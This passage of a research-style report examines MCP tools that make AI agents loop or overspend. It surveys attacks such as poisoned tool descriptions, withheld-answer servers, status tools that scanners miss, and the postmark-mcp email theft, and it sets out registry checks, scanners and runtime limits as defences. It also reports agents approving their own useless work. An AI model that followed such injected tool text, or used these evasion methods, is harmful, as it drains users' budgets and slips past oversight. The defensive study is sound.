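Its example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share a job. Suppose someone adds a server for GitHub, the site where programmers store code. The system can now reach the same project through a web browser, the command line and the new server. If one agent switches to a different branch (a parallel version of the code) in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. Another agent may then look for a change, not find it, and start debugging a problem that does not exist, even though each tool's output was accurate for the part of the system it can access.

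Overlap between tools is common. Microsoft found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, including 32 called `search`, each on a different server. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that repeated names and overlapping descriptions can lead models to choose arbitrarily. One server offered 256 tools, although OpenAI accepts at most 128 at once and suggests using fewer than 20. Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but a user can connect many servers.

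The survey shows how often the conditions for interference occur, but not how often interference results, because Microsoft tested the servers one at a time and did not give agents whole tasks with different combinations of tools. In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk by Easterbrook and Payne about the same work, Payne says the team does see added tools reduce performance in practice, but gives no rate. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) comes closer to measuring the harm. It found that giving six models automatic access to MCP tools lowered their accuracy by an average of 9.5% on three kinds of task. This figure measures accuracy rather than loops, but it shows that outside text can disrupt a model's work when nobody intends it to.

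### Serena's reflection tools

Serena, the code-editing server that Lee and colleagues included among their ordinary tools, is hard to classify as either helpful or harmful. It works with popular coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A copy of its documentation on Glama lists three "thinking tools", which prompt the agent to consider whether it has enough information, whether it is still on task and whether it is done.

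The last two have already appeared. The remaining one, on Glama's *think_about_collected_information* page, includes an instruction to always call it after a substantial series of searches. Like the malicious tools in the refinement cycle, it uses commanding language, prompts the agent to check its own work and supplies no new facts about the task.

Unlike the refinement tools, the Serena tool takes no arguments, so the agent writes only a short request. With 30,000 tokens of cached history, the call and a brief reflection would cost about a cent at Fable 5.2 prices.

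The replies differ too. According to the code shown on Glama, Serena's "are you done" tool returns a fixed passage that prompts the agent to reflect. The tool keeps no count of earlier calls, and its reply doesn't depend on what the agent has found, so it never sends the agent back to an earlier stage.

These differences make Serena much less likely to cause a loop, but they don't reliably show whether a tool is malicious. A hostile publisher could write a tool with no arguments and a fixed reply, and put the request for further checks in that reply. Serena also includes an instruction to call a tool whenever the model feels finished, which models evidently don't take literally. Whether a tool causes a loop therefore depends partly on how sensibly the model reads it, so a reviewer can't tell from the tool alone.

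Asking an agent to reflect may also achieve little. Park and Choi's agent approved all its own changes, and kept approving useless ones even when it could see the requirements. Reflection is more likely to help if it prompts the agent to check something external, for example by running a test. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) uses a similar criterion: a model is probably looping if it produces nearly identical output three times in a row without outside input. That rule would catch repeated reflection whether or not the tool was malicious, although its thresholds were still provisional.

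Serena has since become less directive in some respects. Version 1.5.0, released in May 2026, rewrote tool descriptions to avoid naming other tools, mainly so that clients could search them more easily. Serena's set-up procedure now instructs the model to ask the user whether to proceed. Asking also interrupts any loop, because the agent has to wait for an answer.

### Why limits stay loose

Developers could prevent endless loops by always setting B, but they often don't. Luo, Dai and colleagues offer one explanation in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026). They looked for ways a hostile user could exhaust the memory or disk space of 20 widely used open-source agents, and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them.

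One agent could download files for jobs such as literature reviews. Its developers had limited each session to about ten exchanges and each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 megabytes in practice. But the agent never deleted the files when a session ended, so an attacker could download one file, open a new session and repeat. A thousand sessions would leave about 300 gigabytes of files without any session breaking a limit. The cap on a single response fails in much the same way when an agent makes many calls.

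Luo and colleagues attribute the flaws to missing size limits and poor decisions about when to delete things. Both partly result from giving agents freedom. A developer can't predict which files an agent will need later, so the safe choice is to keep them all. A strict size limit could also stop an agent from downloading every paper it needs for a review. Loose limits are therefore not always careless, and developers face the same trade-off when they want an agent to keep trying but eventually stop.

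The study is only indirect evidence about loops, because the attacker is a user who deliberately repeats requests and the agent doesn't have to misjudge anything. Its figure of 16 out of 20 also isn't comparable with the 0.7% of projects in which Hou and colleagues found endless loops, because Luo and colleagues searched for a different fault and chose agents that offer web services, which are especially exposed. Both groups report that developers often put a limit in the wrong place. For example, Hou and colleagues describe a cap on an inner agent's turns that doesn't stop an outer program from starting that agent again.

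### Whether more capable models resist better

If better training removes the problem, newer and stronger models should loop less. MCP Security Bench has the broadest comparison of models, although it tests unauthorised actions rather than loops. The next table gives the percentage of user tasks completed under attack, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded. "All" is the average over the 12 kinds of attack. An "extra argument" attack asks for information the tool doesn't need, such as the name of the user's language model.

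| Model | User tasks completed | All | Instruction in description | Fake user message | False error | Extra argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 19 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37 | 23 | 5 | 43 | 17 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61 | 47 | 0 | 64 | 27 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51 | 47 | 1 | 69 | 67 | 83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 33 | 27 | 2 | 34 | 26 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 30 | 52 | 8 | 19 | 36 |
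| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86 | 61 | 18 | 66 | 85 | 93 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74 | 53 | 67 | 47 | 66 | 94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 59 | 3 | 92 | 65 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 84 | 37 | 49 | 0.3 | 1 | 99 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Across the ten models, task completion and attack success are indeed correlated, at about 0.8.

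But the two measures overlap. The benchmark counts a user task as completed if the agent called the right tools, and most attacks also need the agent to call a tool correctly. A model that is bad at using tools will therefore fail at both and look secure. We can infer little from this about whether a competent model must also obey an attacker. GPT-5 completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, but attacks on it succeeded far less often.

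GPT-5 almost always rejected fake user messages and false errors, which suggests that training can teach a model to resist a recognisable kind of deception without making it less useful. Yet it supplied the unnecessary argument in 99% of cases. The request for that argument looks like an ordinary part of the tool's schema, as does the request for a pointless list of numbers in the withheld-answer scheme. A model that has learned to reject fake messages may still supply whatever arguments a schema requires.

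The host also makes a difference. *MCPSecBench* (2025) found that some core weaknesses affected Claude, OpenAI and Cursor alike, but the success of server-side attacks varied considerably with the host and model. This variation suggests that loops are not an unavoidable result of the basic agent design.

Results from the experiments that measured extra steps directly are also mixed. In the termination poisoning work, GLM-5 resisted much better than GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 5 often gave up on the staff directory before the open models did. But turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models more likely to obey poisoned descriptions. None of these studies ran successive versions of one model on the same looping tools, with a high limit and a matched set of harmless tools. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of S training has already removed.

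The rival view is strongest on limits, because a reliable B stops every loop eventually, including those caused by bugs and honest tools, and its absence explains all 68 cases that Hou and colleagues found. Training can probably also teach models to ignore crude orders to continue, but it is harder to see how training alone could tell an agent how much work a particular user wants. In one of Hasan and colleagues' navigation tasks, fuller descriptions raised an agent's steps from nine to 19, and it met ten of the 11 requirements instead of eight. Whether two more requirements justify ten more steps depends on what the user needs and is willing to pay.

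## Checks at the registry and at installation

A registry can reject a tool, and a host can refuse to load one, before any model reads its text. Researchers designed most available checks to find theft or malicious code, and have rarely tested them on tools that only make an agent do unnecessary work.

### The official registry

The MCP project runs an official catalogue of servers, which is still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the catalogue stores each server's name, a description and directions for finding it, while the code stays on package sites such as npm or on the publisher's own machines. The project expects marketplaces to copy the entries, perhaps once an hour, and add their own ratings or curation.

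The registry checks the identity of publishers but leaves security scanning to the package sites and marketplaces. Each server's name includes a GitHub account or web domain, and only someone who controls that account or domain should be able to publish under it. However, one flaw listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* could make the registry accept some container packages without confirming who owned them.

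*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, from Model Context Protocol, describes the registry as "quite permissive" and advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep buggy, low-quality or insecure servers. The policy doesn't mention tools that make an agent do unnecessary work. A weather server that asked for useless input five times before giving its forecast would still work, so the maintainers would remove it only if they considered it malware. A tool that caused loops by accident would probably count as buggy and stay in the registry.

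When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but normally leave the metadata available. Marketplaces may then drop the server too, but it stays installed on users' machines. Some catalogues are stricter. Anthropic requires publishers in its directory to maintain quality and security standards, and can remove a server at any time for any reason, so it could drop a looping tool without first deciding whether the tool was malware.

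Checking publishers' identities would not have stopped any of the looping tools described so far, because an attacker can publish under a real, verified account. These checks are more useful after someone finds a looping tool, because the marketplace can then look up what else that account has published.

### The postmark-mcp package

In 2025, someone published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email through Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' applications. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the publisher had copied a legitimate project from GitHub. Koi Security, the company that exposed the package, found that its first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher.

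ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version of postmark-mcp to 17 September 2025 and reports 1,643 downloads of the package before it disappeared from npm. A public database of malicious packages listed it on 26 September, nine days after that release (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025)).

Users had come to trust the package, which was published under a false name. Postmark stated that it had never published its MCP server on npm and had nothing to do with the package, so an identity check could have exposed the problem at the first version, before any email was stolen. On the official registry, only the owner of Postmark's domain could have used a name under that domain. But the impersonator could still have published `postmark-mcp` there under a personal GitHub account, and anyone who installed it straight from npm would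 not have seen the registry's name.

The publisher wanted emails rather than to waste computing, but a looping tool could gain users in the same way. It could return correct forecasts for 15 versions, then start requesting repeated readings in the next.

### Noticing a change

A host can guard against this by pinning a tool, which means recording the version the user approved and refusing any other until someone has reviewed it. Many installations don't pin their tools. Zhao and colleagues note that a publisher's settings may make the host fetch the newest version every time it starts. PolicyLayer, which publishes guidance on MCP security, advises users to pin exact versions and set an alert for any change. The survey *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does, and reproducible builds, which let other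 people confirm that a package came from its published source code.

A host can also compute a checksum of each tool's name, description and schema, and compare it with the checksum recorded when the tool was approved. This would reveal a weather tool whose description had gained an instruction to take repeated readings. It would have missed the change to `postmark-mcp`, because the new line was in the code. Pinning the package version would have kept users on 1.0.15, so a host needs both measures to guard against both kinds of change.

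Neither check covers the code of a remote server, which its publisher can change without releasing a package. The hostile returns described earlier came from an approved service whose metadata stayed the same, so its checksum would not have changed. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tested six agents with servers that behaved honestly at first and turned hostile later. Its proposed defence, which monitors traffic between host and server, reduced attacks based on deception but could only detect denial-of-service attacks, not prevent them.

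The official registry has a form of pinning for its own entries, in that a publisher cannot edit the metadata of a published version and has to submit a new version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But this does not cover the tool definitions that the server later sends to the host.

A publisher could also digitally sign its tool definitions. A signature shows that the text came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. That protects users if an outsider tampers with the definitions, but not if the publisher itself makes the harmful change, as happened with `postmark-mcp`.

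Pinning also doesn't stop a tool that causes loops from the day it is installed, as the refinement tools and the withheld-answer servers do. And it creates work for users, who may stop reading changes if they have to approve many harmless ones. When Serena rewrote its tool descriptions in May 2026, for honest reasons, a host that compared checksums would have flagged every changed description.

### Scanning a server's text and code

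Scanners examine a server for signs of an attack. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested two open-source scanners on 120 malicious servers they had generated, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which matches patterns and traces how data could flow between tools, found only four. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to inspect the server's files, found many more. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four of the ten with poisoned tool metadata and two of the ten with malicious return messages. Text that makes agents loop is usually in the metadata or the return messages.

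AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents per server, and its results were unstable. At that price, scanning all 16,000 public servers that existed in August 2025 once would cost about $8,000. A large registry could afford that, but it would also have to scan every new version.

### Comparing the description with the code

A scanner can also check whether a tool does what its description claims. In their formal definition, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat a tool T as inconsistent when

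(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

The check compares the function (Φ) and side effects (Ψ) claimed in a tool's description with those of its code. A tool fails if its function differs from the description or if it has any side effect that the description leaves out.

Their program, DCIChecker, collects the code that runs when an agent calls the tool and gives it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the description. It uses one prompt to check whether the two are consistent and another to check whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to decide. To measure its accuracy, the researchers checked 400 real tools by hand. The first prompt alone missed more than half of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but over a fifth of its alerts were wrong. With all three prompts, 96% of the alerts were correct and DCIChecker found 97.5% of the mismatches.

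DCIChecker's detection rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 97.5%. It had flagged half of the 400 tools in the sample, but only one in nine of those it assessed in the full collection. It missed five mismatches among the 200 sampled tools it had passed. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among the 15,000 tools it passed in the full collection, and its detection rate would be closer to 83%.

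The full collection contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. DCIChecker found a mismatch in 9.9% of the tools and in at least one tool on 35% of the servers. The most common problem was a description that claimed more than the code could do. One tool's description offered local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Mismatches can be honest mistakes, such as a description that nobody updated, and a registry that rejected every server with a mismatch would exclude more than a third of the servers in this collection.

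Shi and colleagues didn't test looping tools, but one of their categories is undisclosed heavy use of resources, such as a file search that first indexes the entire disk. DCIChecker found all 40 artificial examples in this category, but the category concerns the load on the computer that runs the tool, not the tokens the agent uses.

The withheld-answer weather server would be a better target for a check that compares descriptions with code, because its code counts rounds before returning a forecast that seems, from the description, to be available after one call. But if the publisher described the rounds as a requirement, the description and code would match. The check might flag the refinement tools for overclaiming, since they are described as validating and verifying work but never run it. Correcting that description wouldn't remove the loop either. The check also needs source code, which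 users of a remote server usually can't see.

### Running a server before users do

*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Connor, a detector that monitors a server's behaviour. Connor first inspects the start-up commands and works out what each tool is supposed to do. It then calls the tools in a simulated host and compares their behaviour at each step with that purpose. It also examines the sequence as a whole, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to an attack.

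Connor had an F1 score of 94.6% on the researchers' test set. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks found. Connor also identified two malicious servers among 1,672 from public marketplaces.

Following a whole sequence would also help detect the refinement cycle. But Huang and colleagues designed Connor to detect system compromise in the form of stolen data, backdoors or unauthorised commands, and a request for another round of analysis does not obviously depart from an analysis tool's purpose. Connor would probably also need to test for repetition without progress to catch the cycle reliably.

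### Why truthful status tools pass

Yu and colleagues ran these kinds of checks on 22 of OverServe's truthful status tools, two tools from A2M, and two from LoopTrap. The table shows how many tools each check flagged.

| Check | OverServe | A2M and LoopTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners from Cisco, Lasso Security and others | 0 of 22 | 0 of 4 |
| Language model reading the source code | 0 of 22 | 4 of 4 |
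| Connor | 1 of 22 | 4 of 4 |
| Comparison of description and code | 3 of 22 | not reported |
| Search for wording that requests another call | 0 of 22 | not reported |
| Search for unfinished reports that keep changing | 6 of 22 | not reported |

Yu and colleagues report that five industrial scanners flagged none of OverServe's tools. Their count combines the four scanners in the first row of the table with the language model in the second.

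LoopTrap's text misrepresents the agent's progress or urges it to continue, so a reader who understands the text can find something wrong with it. The other scanners in the test missed it, and a scanner that relies on a list of suspicious phrases will miss any wording not on the list.

A truthful status tool has no such fault. Its description is accurate, and its code reads one status, returns it and stops. The loop also depends on the customer's request and the changing process, which don't appear in the tool's files. The description check's three alerts concerned details such as how a tool counted records, not the risk of repeated calls.

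The exact counts are less certain than the pattern. The 22 tools include only 16 distinct texts. Yu and colleagues wrote their own versions of Connor and the description check because, they said, no source code was available. Huang and colleagues, however, say they have released Connor's. In this test, Connor's simulated agent made at most eight calls, while the agent in OverServe's main control experiment checked the status 36 times. The original detectors, or a longer test, might find more.

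### False alarms

Searching for changing, unfinished reports caught the most OverServe tools, but it would presumably also flag an honest tool that reports the progress of a long download. Scanning for requests to call again would similarly flag the flight-booking errors and Serena's reflection tools described earlier.

Neither scanner test measured how often legitimate tools set off an alarm, because Zhao and colleagues scanned only malicious servers and Yu and colleagues scanned only attack tools. While designing their attack, Yu and colleagues had a language model review source code, and they told the model that it is normal for a tool to suggest fixing a problem and checking again. A stricter reviewer might catch more loops, but it would also reject more useful tools.

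Even a low rate of false alarms matters if malicious servers are rare. Suppose the two that Connor found were the only malicious servers among the 1,672. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 17 false alarms to find those two. Across 16,000 servers, it would raise about 160 on each pass, and the official registry has few people to read the reports.

Registries could label such tools instead of removing them. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries show users a tool's side effects and whether anyone has verified its description. A similar label could warn that a tool tends to prompt further calls, so users could decide whether the extra checking was worthwhile.

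### Tracing a call to the text behind it

A poisoned tool description can make an agent misuse another publisher's tool. *MindGuard* looks for the description responsible by examining the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of its context as it writes. It works while the agent is running, but could help a host decide which installed tool to remove.

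In a normal call, attention is concentrated on the user's request and the definition of the tool being called. In a poisoned call, the description of an uncalled tool receives unusually strong attention, and the request receives unusually little. The underlying requirement is that

I(T_i, call) ≤ θ

for every malicious tool T_i, where I is the influence of that tool's text on the call and θ is a threshold. A host doesn't know which tools are malicious, so MindGuard looks for an uncalled tool with abnormally high influence and names it as the source.

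In tests, the method detected poisoned calls with an average precision of 94% to 99% and identified the responsible tool in 95% to 100% of cases. It took less than a second and used no extra tokens. The tests covered unauthorised actions, but the method should also work on a description that makes an agent call a reputable weather service forty times.

MindGuard is less suited to most of the looping tools in the earlier experiments, because the agent calls those tools directly. MindGuard excludes direct calls to a poisoned tool, on the assumption that ordinary permission systems will catch anything dangerous. But a permission system is unlikely to block a request to validate an analysis or check a status. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses Claude or GPT through a provider's API could not run it. The provider could run it, and so could anyone running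 an open model.

### Shorter descriptions and fewer tools

A host can limit the length of the descriptions it accepts, which reduces the recurring charge for reading them. Over 40 model calls without caching, a 2,000-token description costs 64 cents at the Claude Fable 5.2 price used earlier, while a 500-token one costs 16 cents. The limit would not stop a loop, because a description can request another call in one sentence. OverServe's published examples of status tools also have one-sentence descriptions. A strict limit could also make agents less successful by cutting the kind of guidance that helped them solve more tasks when Hasan and colleagues added it.

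A host can also load only the tools that seem relevant to the current task. This keeps other descriptions out of the model's context, so a poisoned description for a calendar tool could not interfere with a question about the weather. It would also exclude many tools described as necessary after every other call.

Loading only relevant tools is a weaker defence against a tool that suits the task. A weather question would still bring in the withheld-answer weather tool, and a request to confirm that the staff directory is up to date would bring in the status tool. Almost any difficult question could bring in the refinement tools. In the earlier estimate of average cost, p × L, loading fewer tools lowers p mainly for tools that the task doesn't need. It lowers L only slightly, by reducing the number of definitions the model rereads on each pass through a loop.

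## Limits and monitors in agent frameworks

A tool that passes every check at installation can still send an agent into a loop, so the host needs a way to stop the agent while it runs. In the earlier formula N = min(S, B), the host does this by setting B, its limit on the number of model calls. Most developers start from an agent framework, a software kit with a ready-made agent loop, and default limits differ widely between frameworks.

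### Default limits

OpenAI's Agents SDK limits the number of turns an agent can take. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, exceeding the limit raises an exception that ends the run with an error. Tessl's *core agents*, a copy of the SDK's reference for version 0.6.0, gives a default of ten turns. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, limits steps instead, with a default of 25. In a simple LangGraph agent, the model call and the tool call are separate steps, so the default allows about 12 rounds.

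The Claude Agent SDK runs the same loop as Claude Code. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists no default limit on turns or spending, though it recommends a budget for production agents. *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* shows unlimited turns for Google's command-line agent, but the loop detector is switched on. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* leaves its main detector off and recommends it for smaller models, on the grounds that flagship models rarely need it. That assumption may be too optimistic, since Claude Sonnet 5 made several times its normal number of calls in the OverServe tests.

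| Framework | Default | What happens when it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | Error, or a fallback answer if the developer has written one |
| LangGraph | 25 steps | Error |
| Claude Agent SDK | No limit on turns or spending | If the developer sets a limit, a result that names it |
| Gemini CLI | No turn limit, loop detector on | Automatic prevention of the loop |
| Qwen Code | No turn limit, loop detector off | Nothing to trigger |
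| OpenClaw | Main loop detector off, a narrower guard on | The guard aborts the run |

A limit of ten turns can allow more than ten tool calls. OpenAI defines a turn as one model call together with any tool calls it leads to. TanStack, another framework, warns in its documentation for *maxIterations* that a single turn can include many parallel tool calls, and suggests a separate budget for them. Ten turns with five calls each would add 50 return messages to the history.

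Spending limits are closer to what the victim cares about. Anthropic's optional budget includes spending by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts, so an agent can't avoid the limit by delegating its work. Other settings limit individual calls. OpenAI's SDK supports a timeout for each tool, and Gemini CLI shortens tool output to 40,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Neither would end a loop of quick calls with short replies.

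A limit can also waste work the user has already paid for. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer reported that agents stopped by the turn limit returned neither an answer nor the last tool result, although some of the work seemed complete. OpenAI's SDK lets developers supply a handler that returns a prepared message instead of an error. The message could include what the agent had finished, but the developer has to write that part.

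The security organisation OWASP lists "unbounded consumption" among the ten main risks for language model applications in its 2025 edition, and counts denial of wallet as one form of it. (A new edition came out in August 2026.) The 2025 advice includes per-user quotas, timeouts, a cap on total actions, monitoring for unusual resource use, and a design that keeps part of the service working under heavy load. User quotas do little against a looping tool, because the victim may have sent only one ordinary request. A cap on actions suits the problem better, but three of the six frameworks in the table have no turn limit by default.

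### Recognising a loop

A fixed limit stops every long run, whether or not it is useful. A loop detector tries to stop only the useless ones. Let t_i be the tool in call i, a_i its arguments, and s_i an outside measure of the task's state, such as how many tests a program passes. Detectors can look for three patterns:

identical calls: (t_i, a_i) = (t_{i−1}, a_{i−1})
repeated sequence: t_i = t_{i−p}
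no progress: s_i = s_{i−k}

Here p is the length of the sequence and k is the number of calls the host allows without any change. The detector acts on the first two patterns only after they have continued for a set number of calls.

Three example runs show what each one catches. In the first, the agent keeps requesting the weather in New York. In the second, it goes through the five refinement tools with different arguments each time. In the third, which is legitimate, the agent starts a software build that takes 25 minutes and checks it once a minute. Every check before the last shows only that the build is still running.

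| Pattern | Repeated weather request | Five-stage refinement | Slow build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Caught | Missed, because the arguments change | False alarm |
| Repeated sequence | Caught, with p = 1 | Caught, with p = 5 | False alarm |
| No progress | Caught | Caught, if the host can test the function | False alarm, unless the replies show progress |

A detector that waits for three full refinement cycles acts after 15 calls. It would have to ignore the calls' arguments, which creates another kind of false alarm. A coding agent working normally also repeats a two-tool sequence when it alternates between editing a file and running its tests. Lee and colleagues suggest that calls to other tools may also fall between the stages, which would break an exact match.

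The no-progress test avoids both problems but needs a good measure of progress. The host can run tests for a coding task, but it's much harder to tell whether the fifteenth search for a research report helped. Park and Choi found that the agent's own opinion is a poor guide.

OpenClaw combines the first and third patterns. With its main detector on, it warns after ten calls with the same tool and arguments, and blocks the next round after 20 if the results are also identical. It would therefore block the weather loop after 20 calls if every reading was the same, but would only warn if the temperature kept changing. It would also block the build check at minute 20, five minutes before the build finished.

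If the build tool reported a rising percentage, the results would differ and the agent could continue. But a status tool like the one in OverServe can also return a different number each time without reporting completion. Two other OpenClaw detectors check for alternating calls and for known polling tools that report no change. Neither seems designed for a cycle of five tools.

OpenClaw's narrower guard starts after the host shortens a history that has outgrown the context window. If the agent then calls the same tool three times with the same arguments and gets the same result each time, the guard aborts the run. The guard is on by default. The main detector is off by default, but explicitly setting it to "false" in the settings file also turns off the guard.

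For slow jobs, the host's own code could repeat the status check and call the model only when the job finishes or a deadline passes. Suppose the build agent's first call has 5,000 input tokens and each check adds 100. If the model made all 25 checks, the input would cost $1.30 at the Claude Fable 5.2 price without caching. If the host did the waiting, the model would need only two calls, and the input would cost about $0.08. The deadline would also end the wait if a directory never catches up.

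### Four limits before the next call

Zhang and colleagues limit four quantities rather than trying to recognise loops. Each time a tool returns, the host checks these quantities before sending the result to the model, and stops calling the model if any of them is too high. They tested three levels of strictness.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
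| Prompt tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth from one call to the next | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth relative to the first prompt | 2× | 3× | 10× |
| Tool turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit has two parts. If p_t is the number of input tokens in call t and Δp_t = p_t − p_{t−1}, the moderate version stops the agent when

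Δp_t > 10,000, or (Δp_t / p_1 > 3 and Δp_t > 2,000).

The first part catches a single huge return. The second catches a return that is large compared with the original prompt. Its 2,000-token minimum prevents an alarm when a very short prompt grows by only a few hundred tokens.

The earlier document search uses 5,000 tokens in the first call, and each return adds 1,000 more. Growth never exceeds 1,000 tokens, so the growth limit is never triggered. The limit of five tool turns in a row would end the run at the sixth turn. At Fable 5.2 prices, the input alone would pass ten cents at the third call without caching, or at the sixth with it. A ten-cent limit was well above the cost of the benign runs in the tests, but on an expensive model it would interrupt ordinary work.

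All four checks together took a median of about 4 millionths of a second, because the host only compares numbers. A developer can add them without changing the model or the tools. OpenAI's SDK, for instance, has a hook that runs just before each model call and can edit the complete input.

### What the tests showed

The researchers replayed records of 41 attacks that had continued over several turns. The four limits stopped all 41 at every level of strictness. The growth limit acted first in 40 cases, and the prompt-size limit acted first in the other. Without the growth limit, the host still stopped the attacks, but for five of the six kinds of attack it first let through 4 to 15 times as much.

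The growth limit's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because any sufficiently strict limit will stop every recorded attack, and most of the attacks in the set relied on large blocks of padding, which the growth limit detects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens, which stopped all six kinds of attack too. It acted later than the growth limit, at turn 4.7 on average instead of 2.3, and let through 26% of the attack instead of 5%.

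They therefore built seven more runs, most of them designed to stay under the growth limit. Some grew slowly or spread their calls over several tools, and one increased the model's output instead of its input. Together, the limits on size, recursion and cost stopped the runs that the growth limit missed. The largest cost before a stop was $0.105, slightly over the ten-cent limit because the host can add up the cost only after the model has responded.

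In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's cap on message size stopped the other two before the limits took effect. On a separate system, the host stopped all ten attacks and let the agent finish all 20 legitimate tasks. Those tasks had only four steps each, which is within the moderate limit of five.

To measure false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran 210 honest scenarios on each of five models, or 1,050 runs in all. The moderate growth limit gave a false alarm in two runs (0.19%), both with unusually short first prompts. Because this figure covers only the growth limit and no run lasted more than eight turns, it does not show how often all four limits together would interrupt longer work.

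### Long tasks and the allowance below the cap

The moderate limit on consecutive tool turns did much worse on longer work, interrupting all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at turn six. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that a long series of calls counts against the agent only if the retained text is also growing abnormally. This removed all 60 interruptions, although the spending limit still stopped seven of the workflows.

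The new rule has a weakness that the replay could not reveal. A weather loop or a status check adds only a short message each time, so the text grows slowly however often the agent calls the tool. The host would have stopped after five tool turns under the original rule, but now it has to rely on the other limits, such as the total number of calls or the cost.

Another experiment compared two spending limits on 24 honest tasks, each with ten milestones. One limit stayed at ten cents. The other started at ten cents and rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the host confirmed that the agent had reached further milestones. The host did not rely on the agent's or the tool's own reports of progress.

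With the fixed limit, the agent completed 13 tasks, and the host interrupted nine. In all nine, the agent had reached nine of the ten milestones, so the user had paid for almost the whole job and received no answer. With the rising limit, the agent completed 22 tasks, and the average cost per session rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the rising limit also allowed more spending, so the experiment doesn't show that checking milestones helped. A fixed limit of 16 cents might have done equally well on honest tasks. The check matters more with a hostile tool, because an agent stuck in a loop would not reach the next milestone, so its limit would not rise. The experiment did not test this because it had no hostile tools.

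The researchers switched off the other three limits for this comparison. Each milestone brought in about 18,000 tokens of files, so the moderate growth limit would have ended the job after the first milestone. An agent that reads long documents can't use the same settings as a weather assistant.

Any limit high enough for long jobs also lets an attacker prolong short ones. Suppose an ordinary task costs six cents and the longest legitimate task costs $2. With a $2 cap on every task, a looping tool could multiply the cost of an ordinary task by 33 without reaching the cap. If the tool affected 1,000 tasks a day, it could waste nearly $2,000 a day. Separate budgets for different kinds of task would reduce the possible waste per task. A daily limit on the whole account would cap the total, but it could also stop legitimate work.

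In the Claude Agent SDK, a message still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit starts a new turn and resets the count. An application that automatically queues follow-up messages would therefore need a spending limit as well as a turn limit. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* notes that complex programs may reach the default limit even when nothing is wrong, and explains how to raise it. This advice is reasonable, but a developer who raises the limit for one long job may forget to lower it again.

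### Few servers have any limit

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP server and connection code to see how common such safeguards are. In a first search, which covered only some of the files in each repository, they confirmed a safeguard in 71 repositories (1.9%). They then drew 100 repositories at random and examined all the code in the 95 that were still public. Seventeen of these (17.9%) had at least one of the four kinds of safeguard. Given the sample size, the true share could be from about 12% to 27%.

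Nine of the repositories limited repeated calls or steps, seven limited the rate of requests and five limited the amount of text. Only one limited cost, and none had all four kinds. The search could not detect limits that operators set outside the code, such as in a deployed server's configuration.

The low figure is better evidence about servers than about hosts. A server has no access to the user's bill or the other tools' results, so it would be an odd place to set a spending limit. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python SDK, the maintainers closed the report and replied that the host application is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. The specification also gives the host this job, so a user can't rely on the server for protection that the host's developer has left out.

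### When the guardrail becomes the target

Numerical limits don't detect dangerous actions, so some hosts have a language model review each action before the agent takes it. This guardrail reads the user's request, the proposed action and the material the agent has seen, writes an analysis, then allows or blocks the action. Because the guardrail reads third-party text, an attacker can try to prolong its reasoning as well as the agent's.

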